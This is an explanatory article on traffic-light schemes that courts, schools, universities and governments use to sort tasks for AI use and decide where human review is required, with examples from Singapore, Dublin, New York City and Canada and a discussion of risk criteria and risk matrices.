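# Green, yellow and red: how institutions sort tasks for AI use and decide where a person must review the result

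## What a traffic-light scheme for AI use is

A traffic-light scheme for AI use is a rule that sorts tasks into green, yellow and red according to how people may use artificial intelligence (AI) for them. People may use AI for green tasks, and for yellow tasks if a person reviews the result. Red tasks, or at least the decisions in them, stay with people. Courts, universities, public bodies and companies have adopted the scheme since chatbots such as ChatGPT came into general use in late 2022, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

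Suppose a clerk in a council's housing benefit office has to tidy the wording of a public notice about opening hours, write to an applicant whose claim the office has refused, and process a new claim until it is decided.

Tidying the notice is a green task. The clerk may run the text through an AI system and publish the result without having a second person check it. She remains responsible for the notice, including any errors the system introduces, such as changing Tuesday to Thursday.

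The refusal letter is yellow. AI may draft it, but a named or qualified officer must compare the draft with the file before the letter goes out. The officer's main concern is the letter's content, not its tone. *Navigating AI in the Courts*, Cyberjustice Laboratory's 2025 account of court practice in several countries, includes among the errors that worry courts an AI tool telling someone they have 30 days to appeal when the law allows only 14. An applicant who relied on a well-written letter with that mistake could lose her chance to appeal.

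The decision on the new claim is a red task. An officer reads the evidence, applies the entitlement rules and signs, and may not leave the judgement to an AI system. The officer may still use AI to translate a foreign payslip from the same file, because translation is a separate task with its own colour.

Governments have made similar distinctions. The Irish government's May 2025 guidelines let public servants use AI to draft documents, summarise reports and help with translation, subject to human oversight, according to RTÉ's *What is in the Govt's AI guidelines for public service?* In 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. Popescu (2026) explains in *The EU’s New “High-Risk AI” Rulebook* that a tool that only improves language or formatting may fall outside that category, even in a sensitive field such as hiring,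 because it does not materially influence the decision about a person.

### Tasks, colours and kinds of checking

In a traffic-light scheme, a task is a piece of work small enough to have one output and one set of consequences. The chief technology officer of GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, argued in *Red, amber or green* (The Business Times, 2026) that "customer service" is too broad for a single colour. It includes both translating a customer's message and approving compensation, and a mistake in one has far more serious consequences than a mistake in the other.

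Many institutions call yellow "amber." Some use red for tasks where AI may not be used at all, while others use it for tasks where AI may help but a person must make the decision.

The check on the refusal letter is human-in-the-loop review, in which a person must approve, correct or reject each AI output before it has any effect. Looser arrangements are often treated as the same thing. In sample review, a person checks only some of the outputs, say one letter in twenty, and the rest go out unread. In supervisory oversight, which some writers call human-over-the-loop or human-on-the-loop, a system acts by itself while a person watches it and can step in. Ireland's Department of Agriculture seems to use supervisory oversight for the AI that spots possible breaches of customers' data within minutes or seconds. Its head of data management and analytics described people's role to RTÉ as "constant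 monitoring and evaluation".

The office's choice of review arrangement matters to an applicant who receives an incorrect letter. If the office reviews one letter in twenty, the other nineteen are treated as green tasks, whatever colour it has given them. The European Commission has made a related point about its own categories. Popescu reports that a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk class just by describing it as "human-in-the-loop", because how people actually reach decisions with it also counts.

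### Where the device comes from

Long before chatbots, project and risk managers marked items red, amber or green to show which ones needed attention. Medical teams at a disaster tag casualties in a similar way, with red for people who need treatment at once, yellow for those who can wait a while and green for the walking wounded. In each case, someone with expertise makes a judgement and records it as a colour that a person in a hurry can act on. AI schemes use colours in the same way, but red means that AI use is prohibited, rather than that someone must act urgently, as it does in triage.

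Employers quickly needed to tell staff which uses of AI were allowed. Singapore's chief justice, Sundaresh Menon (2025), recalled in *Judicial Leadership* that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. Banning chatbots ruled out harmless uses such as tidying a notice, but employers who left the matter to staff had no say in how they used chatbots when handling confidential files or other people's entitlements.

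Australia's Digital Transformation Agency sorted uses of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) by risk, without colours. In interim advice to public servants, it called the technology "an unacceptable risk to government" in service delivery and decision-making, How reported in *‘Unacceptable risk’*, but it accepted uses where the risk of harm was low. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) has since replaced that advice with guidance under which staff remain accountable for their advice and decisions when they use the tools. The colours had reached universities by autumn 2023, when a college of University College Dublin approved them for student assignments.

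### The Singapore courts

In November 2024 Tan Ken Hwee, chief transformation and innovation officer of the Singapore courts, proposed a traffic-light scheme for AI use to a conference of 250 judges and court administrators. Thomson Reuters' *AI in the judiciary* summarises his address. He put the review of evidence, summaries and speech-to-text transcription in green. Yellow covered help with drafting documents, in and out of court, and uses that widen access to justice, such as helping people without lawyers to organise their material. He put deciding cases and predicting their outcomes in red, and asked what anyone would do with an AI system's estimate of an 80% chance that the plaintiff should win.

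By May 2026 Singapore's judiciary had adopted the traffic-light scheme as its own model. Chief Justice Menon described it in an interview published in The Star as *Truth decay, echo chambers a challenge for Singapore courts*. Green covered translation and summaries, amber included helping self-represented litigants put their arguments more clearly, and red still covered decisions and predictions.

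The green uses were by then in daily use at the Small Claims Tribunals, which hear low-value disputes without lawyers. According to *Judge, AI* (Loh, 2026), the tribunals began using generative AI to translate notices into Chinese, Malay and Tamil in December 2024, extended this to case documents, including witness statements, by March 2025, and added a summary tool that September. Menon said translation came first because language is often the first obstacle a court user meets and AI had already proved capable of translating.

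The colour shows whether the courts are willing to use AI for a kind of work, but not how well a given product does it. Tan had put transcription in green. But Justice Aidan Xu, who leads the courts' work on technology, said in April 2026 that transcription tools could not yet run with minimal human intervention. He added that interpreting a witness's spoken testimony would probably need people for years to come (Xu, 2026, in *Designing Digital Justice*).

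Red applies to only some of the tasks in a case. *Technology in the Singapore Judiciary* (Xu, 2026) reports that judges may use AI to read and digest material, but that the courts have not deployed it to weigh evidence, apply law to facts or exercise discretion. A judge can therefore read an AI summary but be barred from using AI for the ruling in the same case, chiefly because the judges hold that a decision needs a person who can answer for it.

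It is also not entirely clear what red covers. Since 2020 the courts have offered an online simulator that predicts liability and compensation after a road accident. Menon pointed out that it runs on fixed if-then rules and contains no predictive AI model, so red applies to predictive AI and not to all prediction. A harder case is an idea the courts are exploring, in which a system makes an initial determination and the parties either accept it or go to a judge. On 11 April 2026 Xu spoke of doing this "by AI or by rules driven by data"; twelve days later, in his other speech, he said "perhaps using rules rather than AI". The difference matters because, if AI made the determination and both sides accepted it, the dispute would end without a judge having looked at it. A month later the chief justice was still listing AI decision-making among the things the courts were not considering.

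Accounts of amber differ more. The Star reports that the chief justice uses it for areas that the courts are cautiously evaluating. Loh, a litigation partner at a Singapore law firm, describes it as the category for "closer human oversight". The Cyberjustice Laboratory calls it the medium-risk zone and includes AI-assisted drafting and public-facing chatbots in it. The laboratory's account draws on a webinar for which the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) in the United States listed Tan as a panelist.

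If amber means "under evaluation", a court officer who wants to use AI for an amber task must wait until the courts decide, but if it means "under closer oversight", the officer can begin today, provided that somebody checks the result. The chief justice described red areas as those the courts are not considering, which favours the first reading because it makes the three colours look like stages of adoption. Xu's statement that the courts had experimented with several chatbots and were not yet confident of the answers also fits that reading. Loh's reading is closer to what an ordinary office needs from yellow. A pilot project could satisfy both descriptions, which may be why nobody has had to choose between them.

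### The same colours in companies and universities

In The Business Times, the GovTech officer applied the courts' colours to companies as a way to limit harm. Green work has limited consequences and errors that someone can correct. Amber work can influence an outcome, so it needs a competent reviewer. Red work involves authority that the organisation should keep, especially over a person's rights, livelihood, health or liberty. In medicine, he would class transcribing a consultation as green, drafting a diagnosis as amber and consent to a risky procedure as red.

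Universities colour student assignments mainly by how AI would affect learning. The College of Arts and Humanities at University College Dublin has applied its scheme since spring 2024. The teacher in charge of a module weighs the benefits of AI for students' learning against its drawbacks for them, according to UCD's *Traffic Light System for Generative AI Use in Module Assignments*. The University of Koblenz's *Examinations and AI* likewise ties the colour to each examination's learning objectives, subject culture and format. The harm a wrong output could do hardly affects the choice of colour. Even a flawless AI essay defeats the purpose of a red assignment, because the student was supposed to learn by writing it. Translation, which is green in the Singapore tribunals, would likely be red in a language course.

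Amber also varies in meaning. In Dublin, it lets students use AI for certain purposes under the teacher's guidance. It restricts what students may do with the tool, but doesn't require a second person to approve the AI's output before a student relies on it.

The schemes differ most on what green means. Dublin's students may use AI in a green assignment, within the rules on academic integrity, but never have to. According to iAfrica, Stadio, a private higher-education company in South Africa, requires students to use AI in green assignments as practice for work and lets them choose whether to use it in amber ones.

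| Scheme | Green | Yellow or amber | Red | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore courts, in The Star | Translation, summaries | Uses under cautious evaluation | Decisions and predictions, not under consideration | Trust in the courts |
| Singapore courts, in Loh | Purely assistive uses | Uses under closer human oversight | Decisions and predictions, for judges only | Trust in the courts |
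| Companies, in The Business Times | Limited consequences, correctable errors | A competent person reviews | Authority the organisation keeps | Limiting harm |
| University College Dublin, in UCD | AI optional, student sets the limits | AI optional, teacher sets the limits | No generative AI for any purpose | Learning |
| Stadio, in iAfrica | AI compulsory | AI optional | No AI | Learning, including skill with AI |

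Whatever a task's colour, students and staff at the University of Koblenz must check any AI output they use, may not enter personal or confidential data into an AI system, and cannot pass responsibility to it.

### What every scheme has to settle

An institution must first decide what to sort by colour. The Singapore courts sort kinds of use, and Dublin sorts individual assignments. The Digital Transformation Agency also restricts AI use by type of information, barring personal and security-classified material from public AI tools whatever the task.

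Whoever writes the scheme also needs criteria. Xu proposes that courts ask whether a proposed tool can be wrong, how easily anyone can tell, and whether they can correct the error. *Pillars of a Modern Judiciary* (Kwek, 2026) lists the risks that the courts' internal guidelines tell judges to guard against: hallucination (an AI system's invention of false facts or sources) and risks to human reason, confidentiality and accountability. Neither list would give much help to a Dublin teacher who wants students to learn to build an argument.

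The GovTech officer also questions what counts as review. He imagines a claims officer who receives 500 AI recommendations each morning and has barely 20 seconds for each. The claims officer would spend nearly three hours approving them with little chance to examine any, and an organisation could still label the task yellow. The GovTech officer wants organisations to specify who reviews each task, what evidence and how much time the reviewer gets, and what happens when the reviewer disagrees with the system.

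Finally, institutions enforce their rules differently. In Dublin, the module's teacher decides the colour, and students must follow it even if they disagree. The Singapore courts use their colours to decide what the courts themselves adopt. Lawyers and litigants are subject to a different rule, under which whoever files a document is responsible for all of it, whether or not they used AI. Menon doubted that the courts could check every filing for AI use or detect it reliably.

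## What gets a colour: tasks, data, tools or users

Anyone who draws up a traffic-light scheme first has to break jobs, in four steps, into tasks that can each be given one colour.

Suppose a secondary-school teacher sorts her own work into green, yellow and red. She first lists the tasks she does every week or every term, such as planning lessons, marking essays, writing to families and recommending students for an advanced class. She can leave a task that comes up once in five years until it arises.

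Next she splits each entry until every item has one output and one set of consequences. "Marking essays" becomes at least three items: writing a marking guide, commenting on drafts and deciding the final mark. If AI writes a bad guide, she loses an hour. A bad comment may lead a student to ruin a good paragraph, and a wrong mark goes on the student's record. Some tasks with a single output still need splitting. Translating a letter home always produces a translated letter, but a mistake in a notice about a cake sale matters much less than one in a letter about a child's suspension, so she makes them separate items.

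She then checks what information goes in. The marking guide contains no personal information. An essay has the student's name on it and may describe her parents' divorce, and deleting the name doesn't make the rest anonymous.

Last, she checks which tools her employer has approved, and for what information. This has to come after the third step because she can't tell whether a tool is suitable until she knows what she would put into it. For some employers, this is the only check. Under the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City Generative AI Use Guidance*, city staff should use generative AI systems only where their agency has approved access. That rule is quick to apply, but it covers only access, so she still has to work out what she may use the tool for.

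### One tool, two documents

Suppose a hospital licenses one AI tool that summarises documents. A manager uses it to shorten a government report on waiting times, which anyone can download, for the staff newsletter. A doctor uses it to shorten a patient's twenty-year history before an appointment.

The report contains nothing confidential, and a reader who doubts a figure can look it up. The patient's medical history is confidential, and the doctor wanted a summary so that she wouldn't have to read the whole file, so if the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, she may well not notice and may prescribe penicillin.

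No single colour suits the tool. Green would let the doctor rely on an unchecked history, and red would stop the manager from using the tool for harmless newsletter items. Yellow would require a qualified person to check the newsletter items as well as the histories, leaving less time for the histories.

Assigning one colour to each department fails for the same reason. The records office keeps patients' histories but also publishes its opening hours, and doctors summarise published research as well as patients' files.

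### The New York City guidance of March 2026

New York City Public Schools, the largest school system in the United States, began with a rule about one tool. It blocked ChatGPT on its networks soon after its release in late 2022, then reversed the decision, according to Education Week. Nearly 20% of American schoolteachers reported using AI in their teaching in 2023–24, according to Chalkbeat's *Some NYC teachers experiment with AI-powered tools, while Education Department develops guidelines* (2024), but New York's teachers were still waiting for guidelines that autumn.

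On 24 March 2026 New York City Public Schools (2026) announced a "traffic light" framework and invited comments until 8 May. Seven of its eighteen lines are red, four are yellow and seven are green. BK Reader's *NYC Sets Limits on AI Use For Teachers* lists them all, in wording that matches the passages other writers quote from the guidance. Shorter summaries leave out details that determine what a teacher may do.

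The New York City schools guidance rates some translations green and others yellow, although Gould (2026), in *NYC schools get AI guidance using 'red light, green light' model*, reported that translations "get a green". Translating non-critical messages to families is green. A qualified person should review, edit and approve the translation, but if that isn't possible, the school may send it with a notice that AI produced it and advice on how to get help. Critical messages are yellow. A qualified linguist must review, edit and approve those translations before anyone sends them, and the guidance offers no option to send them with a notice instead. A separate yellow entry covers translated teaching materials, which qualified staff, including certified bilingual teachers, must review.

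AI does the same thing in each case, and the colour depends mainly on the consequences of a mistake. The lines don't define "critical", so whoever is handling the message has to judge. A family that misunderstands a notice that school will close two hours early tomorrow may leave a seven-year-old waiting at the gate, even though the notice looks like routine administration.

Some green uses still require a check. Teachers may use AI to draft messages on any topic, sensitive or not, but a person must review and take ownership of each one before it goes out. That would be yellow in many other schemes. Here the colour seems to depend on who can do the check. The teacher who asked for the draft can do the "human review" in the green line herself, while the yellow lines on translation require someone with a particular qualification. This makes sense because a teacher can judge an English letter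 about a student she knows, but not the Bengali version unless she reads Bengali.

The school system's announcement described green tasks more narrowly than the rule it announced. It recommended AI for first drafts of "non-sensitive communications", so a teacher who read only the announcement would think that a letter about a bereavement was not green.

Grading is red, but the educator of record, the teacher officially responsible for the student's grade, determines what the student knows, and "AI-generated data is advisory only". AI can therefore apparently contribute something before the teacher decides. News 12, a local television channel, reported that AI would have no role in grading assignments. However, the summary in Digital Government Hub's *NYC Public Schools Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes red as a ban on "automated decisions" about students, which leaves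 room for a suggested mark if it also applies to grading.

A teacher who has AI propose marks for thirty essays, then reads each essay and decides the mark herself, has broken the rule as News 12 reported it, but perhaps not the rule as written. "Grading" is too broad a category because it covers several tasks with separate outputs: sorting quiz answers, suggesting comments, proposing a mark and deciding the mark. Only deciding the mark is clearly red in the March wording.

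Two other red lines conflict over placement. One reserves placement decisions for qualified people. The other, on a child's course path, lets educators, school leaders or students override "any algorithmic pathway", which makes sense only if an algorithm has already proposed one. The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, a campaign group, called the two contradictory in *Problems with the NYC Dept. of Education's AI Guidance* (2026) and asked how anyone could override a decision without knowing that AI had made it. The lines would be consistent if AI could suggest a path but a person had to make the choice, though suggesting a path would then be a yellow task and only the choice would be red.

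### Rules about data and tools

The last red line concerns data, whatever the task. Nobody may sell student data or use it to train AI models, and staff may enter personal information only into tools that the school system has reviewed and approved. A yellow line allows AI to find patterns in student data, provided that educators who know the students interpret them. A teacher may therefore put a class's test scores into an approved program, but not into an unapproved chatbot on her own phone. *Red Light, Green Light*, an editorial in Stuyvesant High School's student newspaper, The Spectator, interpreted the guidance more strictly, as forbidding AI any access to student data.

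Staff need to know which programs are approved, but this was hard to find out in the spring. The Parent Coalition reported that officials had refused to name the products, citing non-disclosure agreements with the vendors. Staff can now look up a tool on an internal portal, according to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, New York City Public Schools' policy for the 2026–27 school year.

The ten-step approval review covers privacy and security, but officials conceded that it does not test tools for algorithmic bias or classroom effectiveness, according to GovTech's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs*. An approved translation program may keep a family's address safe and still translate badly into Bengali. The Parent Coalition doubts even the privacy checks, describing the review as mostly boxes for the vendor to tick.

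### From tasks to ages

The broadest of the eighteen lines was defined by its users: students could use AI under yellow for "research, exploration, and creative projects", with guidance from an educator and context suited to their age. This covered both a seven-year-old asking about volcanoes and a seventeen-year-old researching the causes of a war. The Parent Coalition complained that most uses of AI fell under yellow and that yellow gave teachers no clear direction. Only four lines were yellow, but this one covered much of what students might do with AI.

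The yellow category also became looser before the guidance was published. GovTech reported that in drafts the Daily News obtained, yellow meant uses that would require approval. In the published guidance, it meant uses that require "careful judgment", and that judgment was often the teacher's. The Spectator's editors couldn't tell whether teachers counted as the "trained professionals" who were supposed to approve yellow uses.

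Parents, students and educators who spoke to Epicenter NYC were mostly frustrated that the guidance dealt almost entirely with staff. Remapping Debate's *But our deal with the devil will be a good one* (2026) went further, arguing that the school system had skipped the question of whether AI belongs in schools at all and, if so, in which grades. Splitting tasks more finely would not have met that objection, because a parent who thinks a seven-year-old shouldn't use a chatbot will not be satisfied by a better list of uses.

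On 2 September, New York City restricted AI use according to students' grade. For one school year, students from 2-K (classes for two-year-olds) through eighth grade, which most finish at 13 or 14, may not use software with generative AI that students operate themselves. The pause affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026).

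High school students may use AI for specific approved purposes. Up to 50,000 of them can join pilots of five tools, in no more than five classes per school and under a trained teacher's supervision. The pilots also limit how much students use each tool. Students may use Quill, for reading and writing, for up to 15 minutes a week, and Edia, for mathematics, for up to 20 minutes in class but not for homework. Students on career courses may use the AI tools their training requires. The policy bans companion chatbots, which offer emotional support, in every grade. It allows assistive technology for students with disabilities and tools that help students who are learning English.

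Teachers may still use AI for many tasks, including lesson planning and operational work. Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels told reporters that the guidance to teachers "hasn't changed" since March, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026). However, the written policy for the year is blunter about grading than the March guidance. It bars staff from using AI to grade and does not mention advisory data. Although the guidance is officially unchanged, the teacher with thirty suggested marks has less reason than before to think she is within the rules.

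The new policy doesn't use the three colours, but its effect on them is easy to see.

| Use of AI | March 2026 | School year 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher plans a lesson | Green | Allowed |
| A teacher grades essays | Red, with AI data "advisory only" | Not allowed |
| A sixth-grader researches a topic | Yellow | Not allowed |
| A tenth-grader researches a topic | Yellow | Only within an approved programme |
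| A student confides in a companion chatbot | No line of its own, but counselling is red | Not allowed in any grade |

What teachers may do with AI still depends on the task, but the rules now also differ between teachers and students, and between younger and older students. A teacher may ask an AI system for ten ideas for a lesson on volcanoes, but a sixth-grader in her class may not ask it for ten ideas for a project on them. Hidalgo, of the civic technology group BetaNYC, wrote that the March guidelines "restricted nothing" (Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*). That is wrong about teachers, who already could not use AI to discipline or counsel students, but it is nearly true of students doing research.

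Age previously mattered less. In March Gould reported that the school system might approve a tool for some age groups and bar it for others, and officials were already drafting guidance by grade. Los Angeles has temporarily blocked generative AI on student devices in all grades while it writes a policy, according to The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* (2026). Italy requires parental consent for users under 14, according to Engadget's *NYC bans the use of generative AI tools in public schools*.

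A rule about users still needs a rule about tools, because many products that schools already use contain AI. New York City is either disabling the AI features in more than 38 programs or dropping the programs. Schools can keep a reading tutor, for example, only if the company can switch off its AI. Chalkbeat's *What to know about NYC’s new AI ban and screen time limits* (2026) reported that officials had not named the programs eight days before term, and that it was unclear how much AI the city would accept in a product.

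### Arguments over the age line

Mayor Zohran Mamdani compared AI to kitchen work, saying that a six-year-old is too young to slice an onion or use a stove safely, but a sixteen-year-old is mature enough to learn. This is an argument for sorting by user, since the tasks and tools are the same for both children.

Samuels argued that children learn by struggling, as when a first-grader sounds out a word or an eighth-grader solves for x. His argument is a good reason to keep AI out of certain exercises, but it doesn't explain why the cutoff should come after eighth grade, since a tenth-grader also learns by struggling with an equation. It fits better with Dublin's practice of choosing a colour for each assignment. The age cutoff is cruder, but a teacher can apply it without analysing the exercise.

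Mamdani also said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. That is a reason to wait and find out, but the city's five pilots are all in high schools, so the year's evaluation will show little about how a well-chosen tool would affect a ten-year-old.

Some critics think the policy goes too far. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs Digital Promise, a nonprofit concerned with technology and equity, told Education Week that children of middle- and upper-income parents will learn to use AI anyway, and that poorer children will suffer. He has a point about access, because a school rule doesn't stop anyone with a computer at home. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center on New York's approach argues instead that the spread of AI makes it more necessary for schools to be what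 the educator Andrew Cantarutti calls "walled gardens", where children develop attention and clear thinking before they face a noisier world. A school could reasonably care both about who gets to practise with AI and about what children should be able to do without it.

Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group that had sought a two-year moratorium, thought the September policy was too weak. She objected that the screen-time limits published with it were only recommendations after second grade, and that high school students would be "guinea pigs" in the pilots before the city had established safeguards. Keri Rodrigues of the National Parents Union complained that the city had promised parents a voice and then handed them a finished policy. Officials had consulted the public in the spring, but on the March guidance, which set different boundaries.

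### How finely to split

Broad items hide dangerous cases. "Student use of AI" covered both seven-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds, and "grading" covered both sorting quiz answers and deciding who passes. Splitting items reveals these cases, but the list grows quickly. If a school has 25 recurring jobs and splits each into three tasks, it has 75 items. If it then colours each task separately by whether it involves personal information, whether the tool is approved, and whether the user is a younger student, an older student or a staff member, it has 900. Nobody will remember them all, and each added item gives two people another chance to choose different colours.

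A school can avoid most of this by stating its rules on data and tools once, for every task, as New York did when it limited personal information to approved tools. It can also stop splitting tasks when the pieces would get the same colour. For example, one green line can cover both booking rooms for a parents' evening and formatting the timetable. Translation should have more than one line because the consequences of a mistake vary widely. Whoever makes the list should also review the whole job now and then, since errors can build up across a series of tasks that each look harmless.

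Giving each assignment its own colour also takes time. The College of Staten Island's *AI Use Policy* (2026) sets out a traffic-light model in which a department's faculty design and vote on one policy for each course. The college leaves this to the department because writing policy is outside the job of adjuncts, who are part-time teachers hired by the course. A department can manage a vote on each course more easily than on every assignment. But a programming course may include both an exercise in writing a first loop and a project that uses professional tools, and a single colour will probably be wrong for one of them.

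One entry in a task list can cover many kinds of document if it specifies how sensitive the information may be. New York's green list lets staff use AI for "summarizing non-sensitive information". A hospital with the same wording could let a manager summarise a public report while keeping a patient's history out of green.

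## The criteria and how they are combined into one colour

Officials who want to limit harm usually choose a task's colour using some or all of six criteria: stakes, probability of error, reversibility, detectability, sensitivity and effect on a person's rights. The same task often gets different colours on different criteria, so the institution also needs a way to combine the results into one colour.

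### Six questions about a task

In the housing benefit office, each criterion separates two tasks that are otherwise alike.

An official can begin by asking who would suffer if the output were wrong, and how much. Suppose an AI system copies two payments from an officer's notes, £6 for a bus fare and £600 for a month's rent, but enters half the correct amount for each. The office can make up either shortfall in next week's payment run, but until then one claimant is £3 short and the other can't pay her full rent.

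She also needs to know how likely an error is, preferably from tests on the office's own documents. Suppose a translation program made a serious mistake in one of every 200 notices it translated into Spanish and one of every ten it translated into Tigrinya. The notices are the same and the office employs fluent speakers of both languages, but reviewing the Tigrinya versions is a much higher priority.

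One criterion is whether the office can undo a wrong result, how fast and at what cost. If AI puts the wrong opening hours in a notice on the website, a clerk can fix them in a minute, but if the office has already delivered the same notice on 20,000 leaflets, it has to print and deliver 20,000 more.

Detectability depends on whether a competent person would notice a mistake by looking at the output. Suppose AI reads an applicant's date of birth from a scanned passport and enters it in a form. If the form shows the scan beside the date, the clerk can see at a glance that a 3 has become an 8; otherwise she has to open the file and find the passport. An office can improve detectability by redesigning a screen, but it can rarely do much to lower the stakes.

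Sensitivity is how much harm would follow if somebody outside the office saw what was entered into the system. If a clerk asks AI to simplify a standard paragraph about rent arrears, the request is more sensitive with a tenant's name, debts and illness filled in than with those details left blank.

The last criterion is whether the output decides what somebody is entitled to. AI might check whether people applied in time for a £100 goodwill payment, which the council can choose whether to make, or for a £100 grant, which the law gives to everyone who qualifies. A wrongly rejected applicant loses £100 in both cases, but only the grant applicant had a legal right to the money.

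The criteria also affect one another. A wrong appeal deadline is easy to correct on the day the letter goes out, but not once the applicant has relied on it and missed the real one. An error that nobody detects is irreversible in practice, even if it would have been easy to correct.

Shorter lists leave some of this out. In The Business Times, the GovTech officer proposed three tests for any task: its consequences, whether errors are visible and whether the result can be reversed. Justice Xu's questions for the Singapore courts cover the last two but, in place of consequences, include whether the tool can be wrong. Neither list has a question about data. The GovTech officer treats rights separately, as a reason to make a task red. He also wants organisations to reconsider a task's colour when a system gains new data, tools or authority, so that approval to draft a reply doesn't become permission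 to issue a refund.

Tasks usually differ on more than one criterion. With the housing benefit office's refusal letter, the stakes are high, the file is sensitive and the applicant can't easily detect a mistake. Suppose, though, that in trials only one AI draft in 200 had the wrong appeal deadline. An office could combine these facts with a matrix, a points score or a series of gates, and the colour would depend on which method it used.

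### Singapore's matrix

The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) is voluntary guidance from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC). It includes a two-by-two grid, with the probability of harm (low or high) on one axis and its severity (low or high) on the other. Harm here means harm to the person or organisation the decision is about, so a hospital would measure it differently from a clothing shop that recommends the wrong shirt.

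The organisation uses the grid to choose between human-in-the-loop review, supervisory oversight and what the framework calls human-out-of-the-loop. In the last arrangement, the system acts and nobody can override it.

The framework's one worked example is an online shop that wants to use AI to recommend food to its customers. Severity is low because customers decide for themselves whether to buy. The probability of a bad recommendation could be low or high, depending on the system, but because severity is low, the result is human-out-of-the-loop either way. The framework doesn't prescribe an arrangement for the two high-severity boxes, so the organisation has to judge.

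A note adds further factors: whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether it is reversible and the person can obtain a remedy, and whether human involvement is feasible. In high-speed financial trading, for example, nobody can approve each trade. Feasibility differs from the other factors because a task that can't be reviewed may still be unsafe without review. If a task is dangerous and too fast to review, the office needs another safeguard or has to make it red. For safety-critical systems, PDPC recommends that a person be able to take control or, failing that, that the system be able to shut down safely. In 2026, Singapore produced a separate framework for AI agents.

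One company in the framework, Suade Labs, sells software that helps financial firms meet regulatory requirements. It chose human-in-the-loop review because interpreting the results takes expert knowledge and a wrong answer could be expensive for its users. It made this decision without quantifying the probability of error.

The refusal letter goes in the box for high severity and low probability. The further factors favour review, since a missed appeal is hard to undo and an officer can read a letter before posting it. The letter is yellow, but only because the office rated the severity as high. A manager who sees it as routine correspondence could rate the severity as low and send such letters out unread.

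The framework also isn't meant for organisations that only update an off-the-shelf package to a version that includes AI. This may apply to an office whose word processor now has a drafting feature.

### What a matrix can get wrong

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, set out the main objections in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). For example, an office might score probability and severity from 0 to 1 and divide both scales at 0.5. A task is green if both scores are below 0.5, yellow if one is above and red if both are. Multiplying the scores gives the expected loss, the average harm each time somebody does the task.

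A task with a probability of 0.49 and a severity of 0.49 is green, with an expected loss of 0.24. A task with a probability of 0.51 and a severity of 0.05 is yellow, with an expected loss of 0.026. An officer would have to check the yellow task but not the green one, even though the green task's expected loss is about nine times as large. Moving the dividing lines changes which tasks are affected but doesn't remove the problem.

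*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of a matrix that ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order. Cox also found that typical matrices can reliably compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

The matrix performs worst when severe errors are rare and frequent errors are mild. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, notes that such combinations are fairly common and that a random ranking can then beat the matrix. Suppose the two scores for every task add up to 0.75. Every green task then has an expected loss above 0.125, while every yellow task has one of 0.125 or less. The matrix gets every comparison between a green task and a yellow one wrong, whereas a coin toss would get about half right. Office work may well follow this pattern, with frequent typing errors and an occasional wrong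 legal deadline.

The matrix does pass one test, which Cox called weak consistency: everything in the top category should be worse than everything in the bottom one. In the office's matrix, a red task always has an expected loss of at least 0.25, and a green task always has less. The mistakes all involve yellow, where the expected loss can be anything from almost nothing to almost 0.5. That is unfortunate in a traffic-light scheme, because yellow determines where reviewers spend their time. (Whether their time is worth its cost is a separate calculation.)

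Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends matrices because they produce results quickly in a workshop, keep participants on track and make them discuss the risks. He thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. He concedes that users who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda can produce misleading ratings. He also points out that Cox concluded that people should use matrices cautiously and explain the judgements built into them, although many readers take Cox's paper as a condemnation of matrices.

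This is a good argument for the workshop, but less so for the matrix. An officer who thinks a wrong deadline is a minor error may change her mind when the colleague who handles appeals describes the consequences. An office that knows its error rates and can put a value on the harm can multiply the two and do without the matrix. Many offices have no reliable figures, and neither the matrix nor multiplying two guesses will give them a trustworthy ranking. For them, the reasons people gave for their ratings are probably the most useful thing to write down.

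### Canada's points

Canada's federal government uses a score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an assessment before it starts using any system that makes an administrative decision or helps an official make one. An administrative decision is one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

The assessment is an online questionnaire. In the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 points and those about the impact of the decision for 52. The rest cover the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). The percentage of the 169 points that the department scores determines which of four levels the system falls into.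 The duties below come from the directive's 2023 text.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Who may decide | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system, without direct human involvement | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | The system, without direct human involvement | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person, with set points for human intervention on the way | The department's deputy head |
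| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A person, with set points for human intervention on the way | The Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the division between Levels II and III but described people's work in more detail. At Levels I and II, people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. At Levels III and IV, they would also review its decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. The current questionnaire still ties the extent of human involvement to the level.

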